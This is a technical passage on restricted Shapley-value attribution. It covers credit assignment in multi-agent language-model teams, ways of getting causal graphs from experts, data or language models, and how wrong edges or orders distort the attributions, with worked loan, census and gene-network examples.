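|---|---|---|
| Independent | nobody | complete |
| Decentralized | every pair of workers | complete |
| Centralized | the orchestrator with each worker | star |
| Hybrid | every pair of agents | complete |

A complete graph rules out no interactions, so the Myerson and Shapley values are the same by construction in three of the four layouts. For the independent layout, Lu and colleagues chose a complete graph even though the agents exchange no messages. A graph without edges would have been a mistake, because agents can interact without communicating. A team in this layout returns the first successful attempt. If two agents each solve 60% of tasks independently, together they solve 84%, so their interaction is 0.84 − (0.60 + 0.60) = −0.36. This interaction comes from the way the system combines their answers.

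The star is also questionable. In this study a coalition is the set of agents that an analyst changes, for example by giving them a different language model, while the other agents stay the same. The restricted game assumes that the effects of changing two workers add up unless the analyst also changes the orchestrator. But the workers still communicate through the unchanged orchestrator, so their effects can interact. When Lu and colleagues replaced the agents' models in a star, the rank correlation between the Myerson and Shapley values fell to 0.37 on the crafting puzzles and 0.40 on the programming problems. The reduction in coalitions to evaluate was also small, since 37 of the 63 coalitions in a star of six agents are connected.

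Leave-one-out needs only one evaluation per agent and one for the full team. Its rank correlation with the Shapley value averaged 0.82 for removing agents and roughly 0.65 for replacing their models, and it reduced the number of tokens (the units of text providers charge for) by a factor of 2.2 to 11.9. It fails when agents duplicate each other. If either of two agents can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. The office team had two agents with the same role, and its correlation was as low as 0.10.

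The choice among the four attributions made little difference in practice. Lu and colleagues changed agents one after another, following each ranking, and averaged the team's success over the steps. Success was typically about 38% in these tests, and the leave-one-out order did only 0.4 percentage points worse than the Shapley order.

The kind of change mattered much more. Removing the orchestrator had a Shapley value between −0.16 and −0.34 in every team with one, but the value of giving it a different model was between −0.04 and 0.03. The agent that wrote the code was indispensable to the programming team, yet improving its instructions gained only 0.02 to 0.03.

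Xia and colleagues use removal-based Shapley values to find the weakest agent, then have a language model revise that agent's instructions. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez had warned against using such values to improve a team, because changing an important player is not guaranteed to improve performance. Lu and colleagues tested the idea by revising one agent's instructions per team. Success averaged 44.2% when they chose the agent using removal-based Shapley values, and 48.0% when they used leave-one-out values that directly measured the effect of revised instructions.

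An agent's effect also depends on the goal. In a medical team, Lu and colleagues found that ranking the agents by their effect on diagnostic accuracy gave almost the reverse of the order for ethical reasoning. Replacing the models of three agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without lowering accuracy. The communication links were the same for both goals, so no one could have predicted the difference in rankings from a graph of the links.

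### Finding the structure in a single run

Running a team of language models many times takes a lot of computation, so some researchers ask a language model to estimate how the team would have done without one of its agents. Lu and colleagues found that these estimates were wrong in 30–52% of the crafting tasks, mostly because the model predicted success for teams that failed.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also use a language model but give it a narrower job. It reads the transcript of one run and identifies which earlier statements each later statement draws on. The method then works as follows:

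1. Start from the parts of the final answer that earned points on a grading checklist.
2. Trace each part back through the statements that support it, and note which agent produced each one.
3. List the sets of agents that are sufficient to support that part, and drop any set that contains a smaller sufficient set.
4. Treat a coalition as earning the points if it contains one of the remaining sets.
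5. Calculate the dividends of this coalition game and split each equally among its members.

Suppose agent B finds a piece of evidence, C rephrases it, and E uses B's original in the answer. B and E are enough to produce the answer without C, so they get half the points each and C gets none. If A had independently found the same evidence, E would need only one of A and B, so E would get 2/3 of the points and A and B would get 1/6 each.

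This structure describes one run, whereas the Arena graph describes what the rules allow. Jiang and colleagues prove that their attributions equal the Shapley values if the result depends only on which agents take part, the transcript shows all the support, and neither the order of statements nor one statement masking another matters. But the proof takes the coalition values from the reconstructed graph, so it does not show that a smaller team would actually earn those points. For example, if E's usual source were missing, E might search for the evidence itself.

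The first experiment was designed to meet these conditions and used 50 medical questions and three agents that worked separately. The attributions had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.81 with the full Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out, and required about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. In four more complicated workflows, Jiang and colleagues inserted false statements into each agent's output and measured how far the score fell. The attributions had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the drops caused by medium and strong errors. The exceptions to this agreement included agents that contributed little content but had enough control over the workflow to ruin the result.

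They also tested individual links by replaying an agent without the statements it supposedly drew on. The tests confirmed 149 of 160 links. The target statement appeared in 96% of the original replays but in only 2% of those without its sources. The tests cover only links that the model proposed, so they cannot show how many the model missed.

The links depend heavily on which language model reads the transcript. Jiang and colleagues compared four models with a fifth on the same 200 runs. Three of the four shared fewer than 10% of their links with the fifth, partly because one model may split a step that another treats as one. The rankings of the agents were much more stable, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96.

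## How do experts, data and language models supply the structure?

Arena's rules were enough to draw its Hierarchical Knowledge Graph. Tumor growth and loan default have no such written rules, so in medicine, lending and biology an analyst has to get the structure from experts, data or a language model. The information the analyst needs from these sources depends on which restriction they want to use.

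### Four structures, four questions

| Structure | Question | Answer for the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph for the Myerson value | Does one feature's effect on the model's output depend on the other feature? | Savings and income: yes. Savings and length of employment: no. |
| Groups for the Owen value | Should the reader treat these features as one factor? | Savings and income are both finances. |
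| Order for the asymmetric Shapley value | Does one feature come earlier in a chain of causes? | Savings come before income. |
| Causal graph for causal and do-Shapley values | Would changing one feature change the other if everything else stayed the same? | Savings earn interest, so they affect income directly. |

A credit officer can say from experience which features come before others and which cause others. That experience helps little in identifying which features have joint effects, because those effects depend on the trained model. The choice of groups depends on which features the reader wants to see as a unit.

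A question about direct influence can get a different answer from a question about causal order. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, surveyed 20 people about Asia, a textbook network for diagnosing lung disease with eight variables and eight arrows. Their survey design asks whether there is a direct influence between two variables, answered 1, 0 or −1, and how strongly the respondent believes that one variable is upstream of the other, on a scale from −10 to 10. Smoking leads to shortness of breath only through lung disease, so a well-informed respondent would answer 0 to the first question and give a high score to the second.

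Someone who knew the network perfectly would report a link for 8 of its 28 pairs when asked about direct influence, and for 18 when asked what is upstream. Drawing the upstream answers as arrows would therefore add ten that don't belong. The extra arrows wouldn't make a do-Shapley value wrong, since an arrow can have zero strength, but more coalitions would be irreducible and need their own evaluation. Lin and colleagues think asking what is upstream works better when respondents make mistakes, because contradictions between answers expose the errors. Asking about direct influence gives more detail.

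Whether an effect is direct also depends on which variables are on the list. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, asked annotators which corporate actions directly affect which items in a company's accounts. An effect that runs through the number of employees counted as direct because that number was not among the variables.

### A workshop with twenty experts

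Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, documented a procedure for drawing a causal graph with experts. They were studying online consultations in English primary care, and wanted to know which common causes to control for when estimating the effect on outcomes such as hospital use. The 20 participants included patients, clinicians, researchers, health service commissioners and people from industry. They worked in three mixed groups, each with a facilitator, in four phases:

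1. Brainstorming: agree on what the intervention is, then list its expected outcomes and the factors that determine who receives it.
2. Refinement: choose one outcome, start from a graph with every possible arrow, and ask which arrows can go and how confident the experts are about each.
3. Exposition: show the experts graphs that the research team drew from published studies, and ask for corrections.
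4. Reconciliation: combine the graphs and send the result back to the experts for approval.

The variables should be specific and measurable, such as "years of schooling" instead of "education", and the experts should choose them regardless of what data exist. To explain an existing model, the analyst must include its features, so brainstorming mainly helps find hidden common causes. Refinement starts from a full graph because leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another, while an arrow allows an effect of any size. Starting this way also distinguishes arrows the experts rejected from arrows nobody considered. The procedure includes a written reason for each path where possible.

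The experts and the research team both identified seven of the common causes. Another six, such as the clinician's experience, came only from the team, and two, the patient's level of English and digital literacy, came only from the experts. The final graph kept all 15.

Workshop participants found it hard to draw arrows themselves, so the facilitators drew for them. Discussion centered on common causes, and the research team had to complete the missing arrows afterward. There was no time for exposition, and few people replied when the team e-mailed the graphs. The median graph in health research has 12 variables, according to *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*. A graph that size has 66 pairs of variables, so a 30-minute refinement session like the workshop's would allow about 27 seconds per pair.

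BARD, an online system for building causal networks in groups, tries to stop confident people from dominating (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020, *BARD*). Participants are anonymous, and they see the others' networks only after building and publishing their own. A facilitator can moderate the discussion, and the software has a place to record the source of each element. This much process isn't always necessary. *Urinary tract infections in children* found that a moderated discussion was enough because most links were visible events in a clear sequence.

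Researchers usually publish causal graphs without saying what the arrows are based on. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 graphs. The researchers who published them specified no basis for the arrows in 50 of the graphs and reported involving experts in only 11.

### Combining graphs that disagree

A majority vote on each arrow can produce something that is not a causal graph at all. Suppose three experts each draw two arrows between A, B and C:

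- Expert 1: A → B and B → C
- Expert 2: B → C and C → A
- Expert 3: C → A and A → B

None of the three experts' graphs has a cycle, but A → B, B → C and C → A each appear in two of them, so a majority vote keeps all three arrows and creates a cycle. Keeping every arrow that any expert drew would create the same cycle.

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) proved in *Aggregating Causal Judgments* that the difficulty is general. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) restates their theorem for graphs with at least three variables. Any rule that decides whether to link two variables using only the experts' judgments about that pair, without a bias for or against a link, must copy one expert's graph.

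In practice, analysts give up one of these conditions. Rodrigues and colleagues kept every common cause that either side named. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) merges only compatible models. It takes the causes of a shared variable from whichever expert's model has priority for that variable, and proves that this never creates a cycle. Lin and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reliable experts, and modeling both how hard each question is and how good each expert is. If the experts still disagree, Rodrigues and colleagues recommend keeping a set of graphs and checking how much the results vary across them. Analysts would then calculate the attributions once for each graph.

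How much annotators agree depends heavily on the task. For *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a second annotator copied arrows from published diagrams, missing 22 of 879 and adding 5. For *iTAG* (2026), 11 annotators marked the causal links in written texts and reached an agreement score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

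Judging how the world works is harder. Jonnalagedda and colleagues' three annotators used written instructions to label 781 pairs of corporate actions and financial items, and their agreement was 0.60 on a similar scale. They were unanimous on 347 of the 429 pairs labeled "not direct", but on only 95 of the 222 labeled "direct". The other 130 pairs were labeled "uncertain", meaning that the answer depended on a detail missing from the data. For example, an exit plan might affect a certain item only if it involves a foreign subsidiary. Analysts who build causal graphs could use the same label to show which arrows are in doubt.

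### When experts know only part of the order

Experts often agree on the rough causal order of the features but not on the details. The method of Heskes and colleagues is useful here because it accepts a partial order in place of a full graph. It represents this order as a causal chain graph, with arrows from earlier groups of features to later ones and undirected edges among the features in each group.

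Their bicycle-rental model had seven features, which they put in three ordered groups: the long-term trend, then two variables that encode the season, then temperature, felt temperature, wind speed and humidity. They treated the season variables as having a hidden common cause. They treated the weather variables as affecting one another, because they did not know how to separate the causal relations among them. A full graph would have required a judgment on each of the 21 pairs of features. The chain graph required only the order of the groups and, for each group with more than one member, a choice between a common cause and mutual influence.

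These answers determine what happens when a coalition S sets some features:

P(X_rest | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π over groups g of P(absent members of g | earlier groups, and also the set members of g if its members affect one another)

The right-hand side contains only ordinary conditional distributions, which one can estimate from data. Heskes and colleagues used a multivariate normal distribution.

A chain graph would also help in the earlier loan applicant example, which put savings before income because savings earn interest. People also save out of their income, so an analyst can put the two in one group and state that they affect each other.

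The method still requires one answer per group, even if some members share a hidden common cause and others affect one another. In the earlier rental example, where the model ignored one of two correlated features, the answer determined whether the ignored feature got 500 of the 700 points or none. Chain graphs also assume that no hidden factor affects features in different groups.

### Learning a causal graph from the data

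Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, replace the expert with the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal structure in data. It works as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with an edge.
2. Test whether each pair is independent, first on its own, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. If so, delete the edge and note which variables made the pair independent.
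3. Look for two variables that have no edge between them but share a neighbor. If the neighbor was not among the variables that made them independent, point both edges at it.
4. Orient any other edge whose direction now follows, for example because the opposite direction would create a cycle.

One of Ng and colleagues' artificial data sets shows how this works. Smoking and stress are independent, and both raise the risk of lung cancer and increase coffee drinking. Coffee has no effect on cancer. The algorithm starts with all six possible edges and immediately deletes the one between smoking and stress. Coffee and cancer risk are correlated but become independent given both smoking and stress, so the algorithm deletes that edge too. Coffee and cancer risk are each still connected to both smoking and stress, and neither was needed to make smoking and stress independent. All four remaining edges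 therefore point from smoking and stress to coffee and cancer risk, which is correct.

Data don't always determine the direction of causal arrows. In the chain season → temperature → rentals, season and rentals are independent given temperature. The same would be true if both arrows were reversed, or if temperature caused both season and rentals. The PC algorithm therefore leaves the edges without arrowheads, although any expert could supply them. A second algorithm, IDA, considers the fully directed graphs compatible with this result and estimates the strength of each arrow by regression.

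Causal SHAP uses the learned graph twice. It first calculates causal Shapley values, filling in absent features by intervention. It then multiplies each feature's value by a weight:

γ(i) = |W(i)| / Σ over all features j of |W(j)|

W(i) is the feature's total estimated effect on the real outcome. Causal SHAP calculates it by multiplying the arrow strengths along each path from the feature to the outcome, then adding the products. Finally, it rescales all the attributions by a common factor so that they add up to the prediction minus the average.

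The weighted scores mix two explanations, because the Shapley values describe the model's output and the weights describe the outcome in the world. A feature with no causal path to the outcome gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. If a bank's model relied heavily on applicants' postcodes but the algorithm found no causal path from postcode to repayment, an auditor would read that postcode contributed nothing.

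The rescaling can even give attributions the wrong sign. Suppose two independent features have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and contribute +1 and −2 to the output. The weighted values are 0.75 and −0.5, which add up to 0.25, but the attributions must add up to −1. Rescaling therefore multiplies both values by −4, giving attributions of −3 and +2. Ng and colleagues also state that a feature's attribution cannot fall unless its contribution to the model does. This is true before rescaling but not after. If the same two features contribute 1 each, the first gets 1.5. If the model then stops using the second, the first gets only 1, although its own contribution has not changed.

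The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and it samples values for absent features assuming linear relationships with normally distributed noise. The lung cancer data meet both conditions. On these data, Causal SHAP gave coffee zero and smoking 5.35, close to the benchmark of 5.22. KernelSHAP gave coffee 1.95 and smoking 3.24. The benchmark came from ordinary SHAP on a model without coffee, so it already assumed that coffee deserves no credit.

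On real data, Ng and colleagues added features in order of importance and measured how well the model separated cases from non-cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the best alternative 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, the scores were 0.6271 and 0.6263. The standard deviations were about 0.02, so these results are no reason to prefer Causal SHAP. A method can also score well on this test by ranking predictive features highly, whether or not they are causes.

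Causal discovery can do badly on real data. Jonnalagedda and colleagues compared several discovery methods with their expert labels, using 31 quarters of data on 2,901 US companies. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a direct effect of an action above one that is not direct. The discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700, even though the researchers had used the labels to pick the best settings. A simple correlation between actions and later changes scored 0.824. One reason is that 132 of the 222 direct pairs involved actions too rare to reveal a small effect reliably. With the PC algorithm, one wrong test can also lead to errors elsewhere in the graph. The expert labels could be wrong too, but the result is a reason for caution when learning a graph from business records.

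### ShapG and correlation graphs

*ShapG* (Zhao, Liu and Parilina, 2024) instead learns an undirected graph and uses it to save computation. It measures each feature's importance for the whole model, so a coalition's value is the model's accuracy with those features. To build the graph, ShapG sorts all pairs of features by the strength of their correlation and goes down the list, adding an edge whenever the pair includes a feature not yet in the graph. It then averages each feature's contribution over subsets of its neighborhood, sampling neighbors if there are too many.

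The result should be a connected graph, but the rule as printed does not guarantee one. For example, if there are four features, and the strongest correlation is between 1 and 2 and the next strongest between 3 and 4, the algorithm adds those two edges and stops because all four features are in the graph, even though they form two separate pairs.

ShapG's averaging resembles L-Shapley's, but it weights every subset equally, regardless of size. On the loan applicant's path A–B–C, with neighborhoods of one step, ShapG's averages are 16, 29 and 7, the same as the Shapley values. If the three features also had a joint interaction of 12 points, B would get 3 of them, and A and C would get none because the neighborhoods of A and C contain only B. The other 9 points would not be assigned to any feature.

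Correlation is a more reasonable guide here than for a model's output. Two correlated features often carry overlapping information about the outcome, so their contributions to accuracy interact. But some features are useful only in combination, as in the earlier example of a model that returns 1 if its two inputs differ. Those inputs are uncorrelated, so ShapG has no basis for joining them and could give neither any credit.

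On a vaccination survey with 35 features, ShapG took 26 minutes to explain a tree-based model, compared with more than six hours for a method that samples joining orders and an estimated 70 hours for KernelSHAP. On housing data with 13 features, the three methods took 38, 42 and 215 seconds, respectively. Zhao and colleagues also removed each method's top-ranked features one at a time, and report that performance generally fell fastest with ShapG's ranking. That test favors ShapG, which measures contributions to performance, over methods that explain the model's outputs. Zhao and colleagues did not compare ShapG with exact Shapley values, although the 13 housing features have only 8,192 coalitions.

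### Why a learned graph is not prior knowledge

Jonnalagedda and colleagues' annotators labeled the pairs without seeing the company data, so their judgments added outside information. A graph learned from the data by the PC algorithm or ShapG adds only the algorithm's assumptions. If the same data trained the model, the graph is likely to share the model's flaws, so it can't serve as an independent check. For example, a bank that has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted will train a distorted model and learn a distorted graph, and the two may match closely.

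The learned graph also varies from sample to sample. An analyst can resample the data, relearn the graph each time, and see how much the attributions change. Ng and colleagues leave averaging over several possible graphs to future work.

Researchers can also use data and experts together. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) starts with a range of graphs that fit the data, then asks an expert about selected pairs of variables, allowing for mistakes in the answers. The expert's limited time therefore goes to questions that the data leave open. For *Lung Cancer Detection Using Bayesian Networks*, three clinicians agreed on one graph and an algorithm learned another from the data, so readers can see where the two graphs differ.

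### Asking a language model

A language model can judge hundreds of pairs of variables, and ChatGPT has already suggested a causal graph for census data. Lin and colleagues prompt the model to rate each pair from −10 to 10, then use a second prompt to have it check its ratings. The ratings give an order rather than a graph of direct effects, because they only indicate which variable is upstream.

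*Step-by-Step Causality* (2026) queries a language model with yes-or-no questions and assigns roles such as graph theorist and statistician. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) gives the language model a smaller part. Several discovery algorithms vote on each edge, and the model weights each vote from 0 to 10, based partly on how well the algorithm suits the data and partly on how plausible a direct link is. The data still affect the result, but a confident prior belief can outweigh them.

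Lin and colleagues advise treating language models as imperfect experts that can invent links, give unstable answers, and mistake association for causation. For example, a model might wrongly label coffee a cause of lung cancer if the two often appear together in its training text.

A language model may also score well on a benchmark because it remembers the answers. Asia is a standard example in textbooks and software manuals, so a model that draws all eight arrows may be recalling the published network. Its score would then be weak evidence of how it would handle a lender's own variables. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* takes its reference graphs from research papers and has models work from the text. This mainly tests reading rather than causal knowledge, and a model may have seen the papers in training. Unpublished expert judgments about the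 analyst's own variables would make a better test, and a few dozen pairs of variables would be enough to reveal a serious problem.

Lin and colleagues recommend consistency checks, comparisons between models and human review. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately, because the models were trained on much of the same text. It is weaker still if one model plays all the experts. It is safer to use a language model to suggest candidates, such as hidden common causes that experts missed in a workshop, and to have people decide which arrows to delete.

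## What happens to the attributions when the structure is wrong?

Experts, discovery algorithms and language models all make mistakes, so any graph or order they supply is probably wrong in places. Some mistakes only add model evaluations, while others move credit from one feature to another without any sign that this has happened. The loan example is small enough to work out what each mistake does.

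### Wrong edges

Savings (A), income (B) and length of employment (C) have Shapley values of 16, 29 and 7. Savings and income share an interaction of 12 points, income and length of employment share one of 6, and savings and length of employment do not interact. An analyst can draw eight different graphs on three features, which give these Myerson values:

| Edges supplied | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
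| None | 10 | 20 | 4 | 34 |
| A–C | 10 | 20 | 4 | 34 |
| B–C | 10 | 23 | 7 | 40 |
| A–B | 16 | 26 | 4 | 46 |
| A–C, B–C | 14 | 27 | 11 | 52 |
| A–B, A–C | 18 | 28 | 6 | 52 |
| A–B, B–C | 16 | 29 | 7 | 52 |
| All three | 16 | 29 | 7 | 52 |

With only the edge B–C, savings has no connection to the other features, so its 12-point interaction with income disappears. The attributions add up to 40, although the applicant's score is 52 points above average. The analyst can detect the error with almost no work by comparing the two totals, which differ by 12 points.

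The path A–C–B also lacks the edge between savings and income, but the attributions add up to the correct total. Savings and income are connected through length of employment, so Myerson's rule divides their 12 points equally among all three features. Length of employment gets 4 points from an interaction it has no part in, which raises its attribution from 7 to 11, and nothing in the result would lead a reader to suspect the error.

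A feature in the middle of a larger graph can receive much more. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* gives formulas for a star, in which the hub gets a third of what each pair of outer players produces through it. Suppose each pair of 14 features has an interaction worth 1 point, and an analyst connects the features only through a fifteenth that the model ignores. The 14 features form 91 pairs, so the ignored feature gets about 30 points. Each of the others gets 4.3 instead of 6.5, so the ignored feature looks by far the most important.

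Even a disconnected graph can produce the right total by accident. If savings and length of employment had an interaction of −12, the score would be only 40 points above average. A graph with just the edge B–C would give attributions of 10, 23 and 7, which add up to 40. The correct attributions would be 10, 29 and 1. The totals match because the two missing interactions cancel.

### Missing edges and surplus edges

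In the table, adding the edge A–C to the correct path does not change the attributions. If the Shapley value is the target, a missing edge can bias the attributions, but an extra edge only adds evaluations if the graph already covers every interaction.

Without that condition, a surplus edge can make an attribution less accurate. Suppose the analyst starts with B–C alone and adds A–C. The new edge is surplus because savings and length of employment don't interact. Adding it moves the attribution of length of employment from the correct 7 to 11, though it reduces the errors for savings and income from 6 points each to 2.

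An accurate map can also be the wrong graph for restricting interactions. *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (Shan and Chu, 2026) divides toll revenue among the segments of a highway. Some revenue comes from fixed surcharges on particular segments, which need not be next to each other. For example, a bridge and a tunnel might each have a surcharge, with an ordinary stretch of road between them. Shan and Chu's model treats a trip's surcharges as an interaction between the bridge and the tunnel alone. An analyst who used the road map in Myerson's restricted game would give a third of that revenue to the ordinary stretch, even though every edge on the map is correct. Shan and Chu avoid this by taking the interactions from the record of trips instead of from the map.

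A similar rule applies to arrows in a causal graph when a method uses the graph to skip evaluations. In the earlier chain, training affects skill, skill affects sales, and sales determine an employee's bonus. Suppose training also raises this employee's bonus directly by 1 point, but the analyst leaves out that arrow. Setting training alone is then worth 3 points, skill alone 5, sales alone 9, and all three together 10. The chain implies that setting all three has the same effect as setting sales alone, so the method never evaluates the full coalition.

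| Causal graph | Training | Skill | Sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the direct arrow | 1.67 | 2.17 | 6.17 | 10 |
| Chain only | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

All three attributions are too low, even though each value the method evaluated is correct. Data can sometimes reveal this mistake, because the chain implies that training gives no further information about the bonus once sales are known. An extra arrow that does not run from an effect to its cause would only split coalitions with equal values into separate classes. A reversed arrow can change the values themselves. In the first bicycle-rental example, reversing the arrow from season to temperature moves 500 points from season to temperature.

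Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to a wrong causal graph. They also note that it lacks double robustness, which some formula-based estimators have. Double robustness keeps an estimator accurate when one of its two fitted models is wrong, but it doesn't protect against a wrong graph. Witter and colleagues leave the effect of graph errors to future work.

### Attributes in the wrong place

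Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez describe a similar asymmetry for their Hierarchical Knowledge Graph of the Arena game. They warn that placing an attribute too high compromises the results, while placing it too low only adds computation. Everything below an attribute is treated as depending on it. If an analyst wrongly marked the Mage's attack power as necessary, a Mage without it would count as dead, although that Mage can still put an enemy to sleep half the time. If the analyst instead overlooked that a dead Mage's skills don't matter, the program would simulate each combination of those skills separately and get the same results.

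The reassurance about low positions is correct when the hierarchy is used only to choose which simulations to skip, but it can fail under the protocol's own rules for drawing edges. Those rules connect agents to one another only through their necessary attributes, so moving the Warrior's health down to the active attributes would delete the edges the Warrior needs to stay connected to its teammates. Against an idle enemy, the Warrior alone scores 103.3 and the other two agents together score 100. Myerson's sum would add these scores and give the team 203.3 points instead of 103.3.

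### Wrong orders

A causal order can give misleading attributions if it omits a constraint, adds an extra one or reverses one. In the loan example, an analyst might know only that savings come before income. The table shows the attributions that other orders would give.

| Constraint on the joining orders | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before B (assumed correct) | 10 | 36 | 6 |
| None | 16 | 29 | 7 |
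| B before A | 22 | 22 | 8 |
| A before B, and A before C | 10 | 35 | 7 |
| A, then B, then C | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| C, then A, then B | 10 | 38 | 4 |

Reversing the order changes the attribution of savings from 10 to 22 and that of income from 36 to 22. Omitting the order causes half as much error, because half of all joining orders are then correct and half are reversed. Adding an unwarranted constraint also changes the attributions. If the analyst wrongly specifies that income precedes length of employment, the attribution of length of employment rises from 6 to 10.

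The total is 52 in every row, so comparing totals cannot reveal a wrong order. A constraint can change the attributions even when its two features do not interact. Requiring only that savings precede length of employment gives 14, 30 and 8 instead of 16, 29 and 7, because it also changes how often each feature follows income. An undirected edge between the same two features was harmless. The only constraints that are always safe to add are those that already follow from others, such as A before C when A precedes B and B precedes C.

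### A census experiment with a graph from ChatGPT

Lee and colleagues tested how much the choice of order matters by reusing Frye and colleagues' task on real census data, in which a neural network predicts income from 12 features. A coalition's value was the average probability that the network gave to the correct answer. They filled in each person's absent features from the 100 people most similar on the known features. They gave every allowed order equal weight, so the results are asymmetric Shapley values.

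Lee and colleagues first used the coarse order from the original experiment, which puts age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features. They then described this order to ChatGPT and asked for a more realistic graph if the order was unreasonable. ChatGPT responded that the order left out relations among the eight later features, and returned a graph with 26 edges, including education → occupation and marital status → relationship. Lee and colleagues make no causal claim for this graph.

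The detailed graph's 26 edges allow only 9,648 joining orders, compared with 967,680 under the coarse order. But the graph no longer requires race and native country to precede marital status or relationship. The attributions changed noticeably, and Lee and colleagues conclude that a coarse order may significantly alter the results. The comparison does not show which set of attributions is closer to the truth, because nobody knows the correct order.

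They then changed the 26-edge graph in four ways:

- They deleted one edge at a time. Only 12 deletions have any effect, because the other 14 edges follow from longer paths. For example, age → occupation follows from age → education → occupation.
- They added one edge at a time, using 20 random additions that create no cycle. Some were implausible, such as relationship → education.
- They deleted the smallest sets of edges that split the graph into two equal parts, which gave six cases.
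- They ranked the 12 effective edges by influence, then either deleted the top three, four or five or kept only those.

For each change, they calculated the relative attribution shift:

shift = ‖new attributions − old attributions‖ / ‖old attributions‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. In the loan example, omitting the constraint that A precedes B gives a shift of 0.25, and reversing it gives 0.49. Most single-edge changes to the census graph shifted the attributions by less than 0.05, and the old and new attributions had a correlation above 0.97. Changes to a few critical edges and cuts that split the graph produced visibly larger shifts. The size of the shift closely followed the change in how often one feature preceded another.

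For example, the capital gains feature adds an average of 0.0166 to the probability of the correct answer when it joins after marital status but before capital losses, and 0.0204 when it joins after capital losses but before marital status. The first arrangement occurs in 39% of the sampled orders and the second in 4%, so an edge that changed these proportions would change the feature's attribution.

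The small shifts are encouraging, but the experiment leaves out single-edge reversals, which distorted the attributions most in the loan example. A small overall shift can also include a large relative change in the attribution of a minor feature. In the loan example, requiring A to precede C gives a shift of only 0.04 but raises the attribution of length of employment by a sixth.

### Corrupting a causal graph on purpose

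In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with a known causal graph, so they could measure errors against the truth. Their method follows a gradient path and evaluates no coalitions, so the results apply to Shapley-style methods only by analogy. Ordinary integrated gradients moves from a reference input toward the actual input in small steps. For each feature, it adds up how strongly the output responds at each step.

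Like causal Shapley values, the causal version needs a causal graph of the features. For each feature, it fits an equation that predicts the feature from its direct causes. When a feature changes along the path, its causes get credit for the part of the change that the equation predicts, and the feature keeps credit for the rest.

Michiels and colleagues ran their main test on simulated cells with a known network of genes. A neural network predicted how far each cell had developed, and they tested whether the explanation identified the "backbone" genes that drive development. With the correct graph, the method scored 97.8, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 100 is a perfect one. They then corrupted a quarter, half or three quarters of the edges, either among the backbone genes or among "housekeeping" genes, which play no part in development.

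| Error | Genes affected | 25% of edges | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Backbone | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | Backbone | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| Added | Backbone | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| Removed | Housekeeping | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Reversed | Housekeeping | 96.7 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| Added | Housekeeping | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.8 |

Reversing a quarter of the backbone edges harmed the attributions more than removing half of them. This fits the loan example, where a reversed constraint caused twice the error of a missing one. Added edges did little harm, and errors among the housekeeping genes hardly mattered. In a second simulation with 100 to 1,000 features, Michiels and colleagues compared the rankings with true causal effects and found the same pattern for added, removed and reversed edges.

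One suggestion is that added edges are harmless because fitting gives them almost no weight in the equations. Causal Shapley values could benefit in the same way if the analyst estimates the effects of interventions from data. Asymmetric Shapley values cannot, because declaring a causal order excludes every order of adding features that contradicts it, however weak the causal link is.

The tests may also make added edges look safer than they are in practice, because Michiels and colleagues never removed a true edge when they added false ones. When a feature's equation includes all its real causes, a false cause usually explains nothing more. If a real cause is missing, a correlated false one can take over its weight. Similarly, the surplus edge A–C did harm only when A–B was missing. An analyst's graph is likely to have both missing and false edges.

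Attributions can also be the wrong size even when they rank the features well. In a separate test, Michiels and colleagues measured the error in the credit that features get for effects passed on through other features. With the complete graph, the median error in this indirect credit was about 29%. When they left one of the intermediate feature's two causes out of the graph, the median error rose to between 74% and 79%. Hidden common causes are another problem, because the method credits their effect to the feature they influence.

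### Checking a structure

If the Shapley value is the target, an analyst can check the restricted values against a full calculation on a small case. With 15 features, for example, ten could act as players while the other five stay at their actual values, which requires 1,024 evaluations instead of 32,768. Differences between the restricted and unrestricted values point to an interaction that the graph omits. However, this check can miss interactions that involve one of the five fixed features. Interactions also vary between applicants, so a graph that passes for one applicant can fail for another.

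Random variation complicates the comparison if the model or simulator is noisy. Running too few simulations, as in Arena, can hide sizable errors. A test at the 5% level can also be expected to raise up to 12 false alarms among Arena's 240 attributions, so the one significant difference there is no reason to reject the graph. The comparison cannot be used to check a causal order, because asymmetric values should differ from Shapley values even when the order is correct.

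**Test the omitted pairs.** For each pair of features i and j without an edge, choose a set S of other features to keep present and calculate

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

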